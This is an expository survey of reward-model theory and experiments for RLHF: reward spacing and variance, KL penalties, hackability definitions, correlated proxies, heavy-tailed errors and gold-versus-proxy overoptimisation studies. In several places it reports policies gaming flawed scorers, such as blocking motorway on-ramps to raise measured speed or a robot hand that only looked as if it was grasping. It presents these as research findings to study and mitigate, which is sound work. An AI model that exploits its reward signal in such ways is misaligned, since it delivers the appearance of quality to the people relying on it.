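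The spacing between rewards matters wherever the same action can have different results, as it can for a robot or a trading program. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that error-free comparisons between trajectories (sequences of states and actions) determine only the order of their total rewards, which it calls insufficient in stochastic environments. Comparisons between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over trajectories, determine the total reward of every possible trajectory up to a positive scale factor and an added constant.

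Noisy comparisons can be more informative than error-free ones. If people make more mistakes when two outputs are close in quality, their error rate indicates the size of the gap. The usual loss for training reward models relies on this assumption, so it fits the spacing of the scores as well as their order. Pairwise accuracy measures only the order. Skalse and colleagues stress that inferring the gap from errors depends on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. Real raters' mistakes may not follow that form.

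With a chatbot, the score usually depends only on the text, so chance doesn't affect it after the model has answered. The P and Q problem can still arise because a model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Suppose one setting earns a reward of 5 on each of two prompts, and another earns 0 on one and 9 on the other. The averages are the same as before, and squaring the reward again reverses the choice. A model flexible enough to earn the best available reward on each prompt would not face this trade-off.

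### Spacing under a penalty

A penalty for drifting from the starting policy makes spacing matter even for a fully flexible model. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting policy and $\beta$ the weight of the KL penalty. The policy that maximises the average score minus the penalty is

$$\pi^\ast(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, rewrite the objective for one prompt as

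$$\mathbb{E}_\pi r-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^\ast).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is at most zero and equals zero only when $\pi=\pi^\ast$, so $\pi^\ast$ maximizes the sum. A gap of $\Delta$ between two scores therefore multiplies the odds of the higher-scored output over the lower-scored one by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$.

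For example, suppose the starting policy gives a poor answer 50% of the time, a decent one 49% and an excellent one 1%, with reference rewards of 0, 5 and 9. The table shows the optimum at $\beta=2$ for the reference reward, its square and its square root. I rescaled the square and the square root so that all three rewards run from 0 to 9.

| Score used in training | Poor | Decent | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
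| Square root of the reward | 3% | 91% | 6% |
| Reference reward | 7% | 81% | 12% |
| Square of the reward | 15% | 58% | 27% |

All three scores have a perfect rank correlation with the reference reward. Squaring that reward more than doubles the share of excellent answers, but it also more than doubles the share of poor ones, because it shrinks the gap between poor and decent. As the penalty weakens, the order of the scores matters more than their spacing. At $\beta=0.1$, all three optimal policies give the excellent answer more than 99.9% of the time.

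Group normalisation cancels a shift or a rescaling of the scores, but not a nonlinear change. For a group with reference rewards 0, 5 and 9, the advantages are −1.27, +0.09 and +1.18. Squaring the rewards preserves their order but changes the advantages to −1.04, −0.31 and +1.35. An update on the reference reward therefore slightly reinforces the middle output, while an update on its square suppresses it. The order of the rewards fully determines the advantages only in a group of two, where they are always +1 and −1.

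### Reward variance and the speed of training

Even if two scorers share an optimum, one may take far longer to get there. Razin and colleagues link this to reward variance, which measures how widely a scorer spreads its scores over the outputs that the current policy is likely to produce:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r(x))^2\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

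Reward variance is half the average squared gap between the rewards of two independently drawn outputs. Pairwise accuracy depends on the signs of such gaps, while variance depends on their sizes, so a scorer with high accuracy can have high or low variance, and so can one with low accuracy.

The tabular policy shows why a small variance slows training. The absolute values of its slopes, $\pi(y\mid x)(r(x,y)-\bar r(x))$, add up to the average distance between a score and the mean, which cannot exceed the standard deviation. With a variance of 0.0001, this sum is at most 0.01. An output with a very high score doesn't help much if the policy almost never produces it, because its slope is multiplied by $\pi(y\mid x)$.

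Theorem 1 extends this to language models that generate text token by token. For scores between −1 and 1, let $t_\gamma$ be the time until the average reward on a given prompt has risen by $\gamma$. Then

$$t_\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{\min\{1-e^{-\gamma/9},\,1-e^{-7/(3\beta)}\}}{8L^2J^2}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

where $L$ is the maximum output length and $J$ bounds how strongly the model's logits respond to its parameters during training. The bound applies to growth in the reference reward as well as the score. Because of the exponent of −1/3, cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time tenfold.

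A small initial gradient does not by itself prove that training will be slow, since the gradient might grow quickly once training begins. Razin and colleagues show that when variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so the parameters cannot move fast enough to make the gradient grow quickly. The bound is numerically very loose, because $L^2$ is a million for outputs of a thousand tokens. It is also only an upper limit on speed, so high variance does not guarantee fast progress.

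Theorem 2 applies the idea to accuracy. For any tabular starting policy, some scorer orders every pair correctly but takes arbitrarily long to raise the reference reward by $\gamma$. It gives nearly the same score to all the outputs the policy is likely to produce, with differences just large enough to keep them in order. Another scorer raises the reward much faster, even though its pairwise accuracy is at most $2/|\mathcal{Y}|$, where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible outputs. With 1,000 outputs, that is at most 0.2%. This scorer puts one good output far above the rest and orders almost everything else wrongly. If the KL penalty is small enough, its training time is at most proportional to one divided by the good output's starting probability.

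The general version of the theorem covers almost any pair of accuracy levels, and at nearly every level some scorers train a policy quickly and others slowly, so the theorem doesn't imply that accurate scorers tend to be slow. Theorem 3 shows that which of two scorers is better can depend on the starting policy, even when the policies start with the same average reference reward. For example, a scorer that favours one good output is useful for training a policy that already produces that output fairly often, but almost useless for one that hardly ever does.

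All three theorems assume exact gradients and an infinitely small learning rate, and the second and third also assume a tabular policy. In practice, training estimates the gradient from a few samples.

### Testing variance on language models

To test the theory on real models, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the reference reward and trained five scorers on preferences it labelled. The scorers differed in their mix of training pairs from the starting policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A sixth scorer kept ArmoRM's order but moved its scores closer together. After putting all the scores on a common scale, the researchers trained the policy for six epochs with RLOO, a policy-gradient method similar to GRPO, and repeated each run three times.

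| Scorer | Reward variance | Pairwise accuracy, policy's outputs | Pairwise accuracy, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Reference reward itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

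The perfectly ordered scorer with low variance raised the reference reward much more slowly than less accurate scorers. During the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned scorers worked better than training on the reference reward directly. With longer training on a learned scorer, the reference reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained on more accurate scorers typically drifted less from the starting policy in reaching a given reference reward.

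After one epoch, the gain in reference reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own outputs and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of scorers, including the squeezed scorer, which was built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. Variance and accuracy on the policy's own outputs rank the five ordinary scorers in exactly the same order, so results from those five cannot separate their effects. The evidence that does separate them comes from the squeezed scorer and from training on the reference reward itself.

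A second experiment used four public reward models and several starting policies. The best reward model differed from policy to policy, as Theorem 3 allows. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy. High variance makes a policy change faster, including in the wrong direction. Training with this model produced the largest rise in the reward it assigned, but the reference reward did not rise as much because the model was too inaccurate.

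Multiplying all the scores by ten would raise their variance a hundredfold, but Razin and colleagues found in preliminary tests that rescaling did not change the pattern. They suggest that rescaling also amplifies the noise in gradients estimated from samples. GRPO's normalisation cancels any uniform shrinking of the scores within a group. The theorem concerns the plain objective, so its bound does not apply directly to GRPO's update.

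A later paper, *MMR1* (2025), proves a complementary result for REINFORCE without a KL penalty: the expected improvement from an update is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance, up to factors that depend on the model. *ReDit* (2025) adds random noise to rewards that take only a few values, and reports faster training and better final performance. It cites the variance theorems in support, but they don't explain the gain, because they assume exact gradients, and zero-mean noise that is independent of the output leaves the exact gradient unchanged.

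Initial variance can also be a poor guide to how training goes later. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses a case in which the true reward has a higher initial variance than a flawed scorer but trains the policy more slowly. Under the true reward, the policy first settles on a mediocre output, and the variance collapses. For example, suppose a bad, a mediocre and an excellent output have rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1 and starting probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%. The variance is 0.094. Once the probabilities are 1%, 97% and 2%, it is only 0.007, so the policy moves slowly towards the excellent output. A scorer that wrongly gave the mediocre output 0 would start with a variance of only 0.010, but it would not draw the policy to that output. By the same reasoning, giving a bad output a middling score can slow training without causing reward hacking.

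### From small errors to large losses

Slow training wastes computing time, but a policy can also train quickly and end up worse. Regret is how much less reference reward the trained policy gets than the best available policy. A low average error on test data does not guarantee low regret, because the average weights errors by how often the outputs occur in the data, and training changes those frequencies. The earlier example of a misplaced output at the top of an otherwise perfect list is an extreme case.

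A KL penalty helps, but less than one might hope. Suppose a scorer gives 1 to a harmful output that the starting policy produces once in 10,000 attempts, and 0 to everything else. From the formula for the penalised optimum, the harmful output takes up more than half of the trained policy's outputs once

$$\beta<\frac{1}{\ln 9{,}999}\approx 0.109.$$

If the output occurred once in 100 million attempts, the threshold would be about 0.054, so making the error 10,000 times rarer only halves the penalty needed to contain it. A test on 1,000 outputs from the starting policy would probably miss the error in either case.

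One response is to require a scorer that can never reward a change for the worse. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two rewards hackable if switching between some pair of policies raises one reward's average and lowers the other's. Otherwise, the rewards are unhackable. P and Q show that a reward and its square are hackable, even though they order individual outcomes identically.

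Their main theorem shows that this standard is demanding. It applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions where the available policies include an open set, which roughly means that they include some policy and every small change to its action probabilities. Two unhackable rewards must then rank all the available policies identically, unless one of them rates every policy the same. The result still holds when only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, are available.

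For a single prompt, the average reward is $\sum_y\pi(y)r(y)$, so a small change $d$ in the probabilities changes it by $\sum_y d(y)r(y)$. Given two non-constant rewards, some $d$ raises the average of one and lowers the average of the other, unless one reward is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number, both of which group normalisation removes, are therefore the only changes to a reward that preserve which $d$ raise its average.

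Finite sets of policies allow more freedom. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any reward and any finite set of policies that do not all behave identically, there is a different, unhackable reward that is not constant across the set. In their example, a robot chooses which rooms to clean among an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because cleaning more of those two rooms never gives a lower true total, even if the alternative includes the kitchen. But a reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

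If the robot can act at random, even the first scorer ranks some policies in the wrong order. Always cleaning only the attic earns 1 from both the scorer and the reference reward. Always cleaning the kitchen, and the attic nine times out of ten, earns 0.9 from the scorer but 1.9 from the reference reward.

In that pair, though, the lower-scoring policy is better, and training on the scorer might never switch from it to the worse one. The definition counts every disagreement, whether or not training would encounter it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that it is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. Since nearly every learned scorer fails the definition, it cannot help a developer choose between two of them. It does support their advice to check the trained policy before using it, rather than relying on the scorer.

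Another option is to stop training before the reference reward can fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a stopping rule that prevented any fall in all of the paper's experiments. Because the rule is cautious, it lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment.

### Correlation under the starting policy

A weaker and more practical standard requires the scorer to agree with the reference reward only on ordinary behaviour. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a correlated proxy as a scorer with a positive Pearson correlation with the reference reward on the situations and actions a base policy encounters. They call the proxy hackable if a policy that maximises its score earns less reference reward than the base policy.

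Their traffic simulation illustrates the definition. A few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers, and the aim is to shorten everyone's journey. Average speed is a sensible score in normal driving because faster traffic means shorter journeys. But a policy trained on this score learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never block on-ramps, so the correlation measured on their driving did not reveal the problem.

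The main theorem limits the damage by limiting how far the policy moves. Let $\rho$ be the correlation under the base policy $\pi_0$, $R$ the reference reward, $\tilde R$ the scorer, $J$ the average reward, and $\sigma$ a standard deviation under the base policy. For any policy $\pi$ that does only things the base policy sometimes does,

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac1\rho\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

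The $\chi^2$ divergence measures how differently the two policies distribute their visits over situations and actions. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, it compares the two policies' output distributions.

To derive the bound, we standardise both rewards so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy $\pi_0$. The score is then $\rho$ times the reference reward plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times an error that has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the reference reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from $\pi_0$ to $\pi$ can raise the average error by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so the error can add at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$ to the average score. Subtracting this amount from the gain in score and dividing by $\rho$ gives the bound.

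In best-of-n selection, the guarantee disappears quickly as $n$ grows. If scores have no ties, selecting the best of $n$ outputs gives $\chi^2=(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$. With normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.9, best-of-16 guarantees a gain in reference reward of at least 0.66 standard deviations, but at best-of-100 the bound is negative, so no gain is guaranteed. With a correlation of 0.5, the guaranteed gain is 0.09 at best-of-4, and there is none at best-of-16. These are worst-case bounds; if the score and the reference reward were jointly normal, best-of-4 with a correlation of 0.5 would gain 0.51.

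The theorem requires a Pearson correlation, which can be low even when the rank correlation is high. If the reference reward $V$ has a standard normal distribution and the score is $e^{3V}$, the Spearman correlation is 1 but the Pearson correlation is only about 0.03. The correlation must also hold under the base policy, so measuring it on a benchmark's outputs does not meet the requirement. The theorem does not guarantee that any policy with a positive bound exists.

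Laidlaw and colleagues turned the bound into a training penalty and tested it in five environments. In the traffic simulation, the base policy had a reference reward of −2.28 (in thousands). Training on speed without a penalty lowered this to −57.38, while training with the best penalty on the $\chi^2$ divergence raised it to −1.15. In a simulation of insulin treatment, penalising changes in the policy's actions, as RLHF does, did not improve on the base policy. Small changes in dosage added up to dangerous glucose levels. Penalising changes in the situations the policy reached worked much better. For a language model, where the two approaches coincide, the reward was 16.94 with the $\chi^2$ penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty, compared with 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 without a penalty. These results use the best penalty weight for each method, which a developer would find harder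 to identify without the reference reward.

Two later papers build on this work. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the definition and proves that its repaired scorer is not hackable in this sense. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) bounds the error that arises when limited data is used to estimate how differently two policies distribute their visits.

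### Rare, enormous errors

A KL penalty can fail completely if the scorer occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the score as the reference reward plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$ with $a>0$. Their first theorem shows that if scores under the starting policy are heavy-tailed, then for any target average score and any positive limit on KL divergence from the starting policy, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

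A policy can raise its average score with little KL divergence from the starting policy by producing extremely high-scoring outputs slightly more often. Suppose the starting policy exceeds a score of $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. Raising the probability of a score above 1,000 to 1% adds at least about 10 to the average score and takes 0.15 nats of KL divergence (nats are the units given by natural logarithms). Raising the probability of a score above a million to 0.001% adds at least as much and takes only 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, where the probability of exceeding $t$ is $e^{-t}$, each of these changes would take about 10 nats.

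Such a policy behaves almost like the starting policy, so if the reference reward is light-tailed, the average reference reward hardly changes. The score can rise sharply while the outputs get no better, even when the scorer orders outputs perfectly. The score $e^{3V}$ from the earlier example is heavy-tailed although the reward $V$ is not, and any rank correlation is the same for both. Best-of-n would work equally well with either one, but the KL-penalised objective for $e^{3V}$ has no maximum.

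Kwa and colleagues argue that weakening the KL penalty can raise the average reference reward without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of the reference reward, and the reference reward has no upper bound. They also consider a developer who discards every output whose learned reward is below a rising cut-off. They find that the average reference reward of the remaining outputs keeps rising if the error is independent and light-tailed, under slightly stronger conditions than before, but falls back to its starting value if the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed.

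Independence is a strong condition, and an error that averages zero at every reward level is not enough. In the paper's counterexample, the reference reward is standard normal. The score is exact for outputs with rewards beyond ±1, but outputs with rewards between −1 and 1 get a normal error with variance 4. The Pearson correlation between score and reward is about 0.52, but almost all extremely high scores come from outputs with rewards between −1 and 1, because only those scores have errors. As the cut-off score rises, the average reward of the outputs above it approaches 1, not 0 as the paper states, because outputs with rewards near 1 need slightly smaller errors to pass. The average reward stays bounded with either limit.

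To see which case applies in practice, the researchers used two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to score 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences generated by a Llama chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, although the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring text found nothing that a policy could exploit at low KL divergence. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible text, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

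The theorems also show only that these bad policies exist, not that training will find them. A developer can rule them out by capping the score, since a bounded score cannot be heavy-tailed. But a cap can introduce another error when the actual gains or losses are heavy-tailed. For example, if a trading program's reward ignores any profit or loss beyond a certain amount, it penalizes a ruinous loss no more than a loss of that amount.

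## Experiments with a known reference reward

In theory, training on two equally accurate reward models can produce very different policies. Measuring how often this happens in practice requires many reward models, a policy trained on each, and a reference reward for every output of those policies. Human ratings are too expensive for this, so researchers usually use a separate reward model as the reference, as Razin and colleagues did with ArmoRM.

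### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series. Their experiments had four steps.

1. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters rated pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the researchers marked the response with the higher rating as preferred.
2. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels.
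3. They used best-of-n or PPO to find or produce responses that a proxy scores highly.
4. The gold model rated the results.

The gold rating first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, it followed the curve $R=d(\alpha-\beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. This curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. Gao and colleagues chose its form using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then confirmed it on samples of up to 60,000 responses. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so for a given $\alpha$ the gold rating peaked later and higher.

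They suspected that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would hold up equally well under optimisation, whatever their size and amount of training data. If so, this loss could be used to test a proxy before optimising against it. They plotted the loss against the gold rating of the responses each proxy picked as the best of 1,000, and found only weak support for the hypothesis.

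The design provides a reference reward for every output at every stage of training, without rating noise. Researchers can also train a second policy directly on the reference reward and see how much worse the policy trained on the flawed scorer performs, a comparison that is impossible with human raters.

These experiments can't show whether people would like the result. Gao and colleagues point out that human labels can differ from what people want, citing a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A gold model trained on such labels may share the raters' blind spots, and a policy that exploits them would then score well on both the gold and proxy models. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models tend to resemble one another. If the gold and proxy models make the same mistakes, the experiment will understate overoptimisation. Researchers usually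 make the gold model much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this imitates real conditions, where human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

### Ten scorers and ninety pairs

Wen and colleagues used the design to test accuracy itself as a measure. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 105,000 comparisons from eight public datasets, flipping a different share of the labels for each. The flips overlapped, so training sets with 5% and 15% of labels flipped would differ in 10% of their labels.

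They then optimised one policy towards each reward model. Any of the ten models can serve as the reference reward, with the other nine as flawed scorers, which gives 10 × 9 = 90 pairs from ten training runs. The policy trained on the reference model is the benchmark.

Their measure of the outcome is the normalised drop ratio,

$$\mathrm{NDR}=\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^\ast)-J(\pi_0)},$$

where $J$ is the average reference reward, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, $\pi$ the policy optimised towards the flawed scorer, and $\pi^\ast$ the policy optimised towards the reference reward with the same settings. If the starting policy earns 2, the benchmark 10 and the policy in question 8, the ratio is 6/8 = 0.75. Despite the name, a higher ratio means less loss. A ratio of 1 means that the scorer's errors cost nothing, and a negative ratio means that the policy got worse.

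Wen and colleagues measured pairwise accuracy on the responses in RewardBench and optimised on its 2,733 distinct prompts. Best-of-n used 1,280 candidates per prompt, and PPO ran without a KL penalty.

| | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation of accuracy with the ratio | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Kendall | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Pearson | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate scorer's policy | 0.63 | 0.52 |

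Accuracy is therefore informative, but scorers with similar accuracy often led to quite different ratios. The last row matters most to a developer who must choose one scorer. A policy that always came second would have a mean reciprocal rank of 0.5, and a random choice among nine would average 0.31.

These correlations are less certain than they would be with 90 independent pairs, because the pairs all reuse the same ten reward models and ten policies. An appendix with PPO results for the same reward models at several KL penalties gives an idea of the uncertainty. Its Spearman correlation at zero penalty is 0.48 instead of 0.61, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. At a penalty of 0.05 the correlation is 0.67, but the most accurate scorer's policy ranks lower, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.40.

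The correlation also depends on how the scorers differ. Random label flips mainly add noise, while a scorer trained on real preferences may have a consistent bias, for example towards long answers. Wen and colleagues also tested best-of-n with reward models of different sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and with reward models trained on different amounts of data. The correlation was much lower for the second group, possibly because those models were too similar to distinguish by accuracy. They also used public reward models to select the best of 32 responses, and GPT-4o graded each model's selections. More accurate reward models tended to do better, but again those with similar accuracy gave varying results.

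The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that most benchmarks still use accuracy and that its relationship to the trained policy's performance remains poorly understood, citing this experiment.

### More responses or a different statistic

Wen and colleagues next tested whether another statistic would predict the outcome better than the baseline, pairwise accuracy with two responses per prompt. They sampled five responses per prompt, computed a range of measures, and correlated each with the normalised drop ratio.

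| Measure | Responses per prompt | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 2 | 0.635 ± 0.039 | 0.642 ± 0.047 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 5 | 0.656 ± 0.015 | 0.671 ± 0.018 |
| Spearman | 5 | 0.664 ± 0.015 | 0.680 ± 0.019 |
| Kendall | 5 | 0.665 ± 0.016 | 0.686 ± 0.019 |
| Pearson | 5 | 0.663 ± 0.012 | 0.685 ± 0.016 |
| Chatterjee's ξ | 5 | 0.677 ± 0.026 | 0.688 ± 0.026 |
| NDCG | 5 | 0.655 ± 0.032 | 0.658 ± 0.039 |
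| Reward of the top pick | 5 | 0.666 ± 0.020 | 0.670 ± 0.024 |
| Calibration error | 5 | 0.173 ± 0.016 | 0.063 ± 0.014 |

The figures are Spearman correlations averaged over 64 test sets with freshly sampled responses, and the ± values show the variation between sets. For PPO, Kendall beats accuracy on five responses by 0.015, which is less than this variation, so a developer with a single test set couldn't count on the advantage. The ± values don't include the uncertainty from having only ten scorers.

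A stronger reason to disregard the gap between 0.671 and 0.686 is that, without ties, Kendall correlation is only a rescaled pairwise accuracy. Both measures then put any group of scorers in the same order, so their rank correlations with the outcome should be identical. Wen and colleagues say that ties were rare, so the gap probably reflects the handling of those few ties or different random samples. Other gaps of this size in the table deserve the same caution.

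Most of the improvement comes from the additional responses. Going from two responses per prompt to five raises the correlation for accuracy from 0.642 to 0.671, about two thirds of the way to Kendall's 0.686. It also cuts the variation between test sets by more than half, as expected when each prompt supplies ten pairs instead of one.

More responses per prompt mean more labelling, so Wen and colleagues also compared test sets of equal size. With the total number of responses fixed, adding responses per prompt was generally better than adding prompts, although the advantage shrank as the test set grew. They then fixed the number of pairwise comparisons, simulating raters who make mistakes and a sorting procedure that ranks the responses. More responses per prompt still helped for best-of-n, with quickly diminishing returns, but made no significant difference for PPO.

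ξ has the highest averages, but it would be a risky choice on its own. It sorts the outputs by reference reward and adds up the jumps in score rank between neighbours:

$$\xi=1-\frac{3\sum_i |R_{i+1}-R_i|}{N^2-1}.$$

Five outputs in perfect order have four jumps of one rank each, so ξ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Five outputs in reverse order also give 0.5, so ξ can't distinguish the best possible scorer from the worst. This did no harm here because all ten scorers were at least roughly right.

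Calibration error, at the other end of the table, is almost useless as a predictor. It measures whether the chances implied by the gaps between scores match the actual chances that one response is better than another. Doubling all scores changes the implied chances but does not change any best-of-n choice.

The choice of test responses mattered more than the choice of ranking measure. RewardBench's own pairs gave a correlation of 0.753 for best-of-n, higher than any measure on the five sampled responses, but only 0.610 for PPO. With two responses per prompt, responses from the model about to be trained gave the highest correlation for PPO, at 0.648, but the lowest of the four models tested for best-of-n, at 0.644.

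The correlation also depends on which prompts are used to measure accuracy. With best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the outcome on mathematics prompts, while accuracy on other kinds of prompt had a correlation of at most 0.34. With PPO, the correlations with the same outcome were 0.15 for accuracy on mathematics prompts and 0.31 for accuracy on safety prompts. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt influence one another during PPO, because all of them update the same policy.

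### The truth-plus-noise model

The simplest model that explains why accuracy predicts the outcome, but only imperfectly, treats the score as the reference reward plus independent noise, $r=r^\ast+z$, and assumes both are normally distributed with mean zero. The reference reward has standard deviation $\sigma_r$, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$.

Consider two random outputs to one prompt. Their true difference has standard deviation $\sqrt2\,\sigma_r$, and the difference between their noise terms has standard deviation $\sqrt2\,\sigma$. Divide each difference by its standard deviation and plot the two results as a point in the plane. Because they are independent standard normal variables, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The scorer reverses the pair when the noise difference has the opposite sign to the true difference and outweighs it. This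 happens in two opposite wedges, each with an angle of $\arctan(\sigma/\sigma_r)$, so pairwise accuracy is

$$P=1-\frac1\pi\arctan\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_r}.$$

Gao and colleagues derive the other half of the model. Among outputs with score $c$, the average reference reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r^\ast\mid r=c]=\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2}\,c .$$

Wen and colleagues use the fraction in this formula, $d_\pi$, to measure overoptimisation. It is the share of a gain in score that is real. They work out its relationship to accuracy numerically, but the two formulas combine into a simple equation:

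$$d_\pi=\cos^2(\pi P).$$

At 60% accuracy, only about 10% of a gain in score is real. At 75%, where the noise is as large as the signal, half of the gain is real, and at 90%, about 90% of it is.

The model also predicts the normalised drop ratio for best-of-n. If the highest-scored of $n$ outputs is $k$ standard deviations above the average score, its reference reward is $\rho k$ standard deviations above the average reference reward, where $\rho=\sqrt{d_\pi}$ is the Pearson correlation between score and reference reward. With a perfect scorer, the reference reward would be $k$ standard deviations above its average, so the ratio is $\rho$ for every $n$, which is 0.71 at 75% accuracy and 0.95 at 90%.

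If the model were right, ranking scorers by accuracy would give the same order as ranking them by outcome, apart from measurement error. Ranking them by Spearman, Kendall or Pearson correlation would also give that order, because each of these rises with $\rho$ when the distributions are normal. The choice between these statistics therefore matters only where the model is wrong.

The truth-plus-noise model fails in places. It implies that the reference reward always rises with the score, so the falling curves that Gao and colleagues observed need another explanation. Wen and colleagues found scorers whose values of $d_\pi$ lay far from the predicted curve. Stronger best-of-n selection produced almost no decline in reference reward when the reference was the reward model trained without flipped labels. But when the reference was the model trained with 15% flipped labels, nearly all the other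 scorers led to a clear decline, even though some pairs of scorer and reference in the two groups had similar accuracy.

Swapping which of two reward models is the scorer and which is the reference gives a particularly clean test. Pairwise accuracy stays the same, since it only counts how often the two models agree on an order, and so do the Spearman, Kendall and Pearson correlations. None of these four statistics can therefore explain a difference between the two directions. Wen and colleagues found no obvious symmetry in the normalised drop ratios, and PPO produced more extreme values than best-of-n. A measure based on the scorer's top pick could in principle explain such a difference, because it treats the scorer and the reference differently.

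Gao and colleagues explain the decline using Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of four ways that optimising a measure can go wrong. In the "regressional" kind, the measure is the truth plus noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, when height is only imperfectly correlated with ability. In the "extremal" kind, optimisation leads to outputs unlike those the scorer was trained on, where the relationship between score and quality no longer holds. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the scorer learns to reward length, but beyond some point extra length stops helping. Gao and colleagues think this kind is the main cause of the falling curves. In the "causal" kind, the scorer rewards something that accompanies quality but doesn't produce it. In the "adversarial" kind, the policy actively manipulates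 the scorer, which Gao and colleagues thought was beyond the models they tested.

Heavy-tailed noise is enough to cause a decline without any such shift. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the score and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores. A moderately high score is then good evidence of quality, but an extremely high one is more likely to result from a large error.

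A large re-run of the original design suggests that the normal model is still a good first approximation for best-of-n. To study how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons $M$, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the reference and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons.

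Their theory assumes that responses have independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the data reveal nothing about the rest. Even a perfect use of the data therefore can't beat choosing the best of $2M$ random draws. If only a share $p$ of responses is relevant to a given prompt, there are about $2pM$ useful draws. A limit $K$ on the KL divergence from the starting policy imposes a second bound, and together they give

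$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

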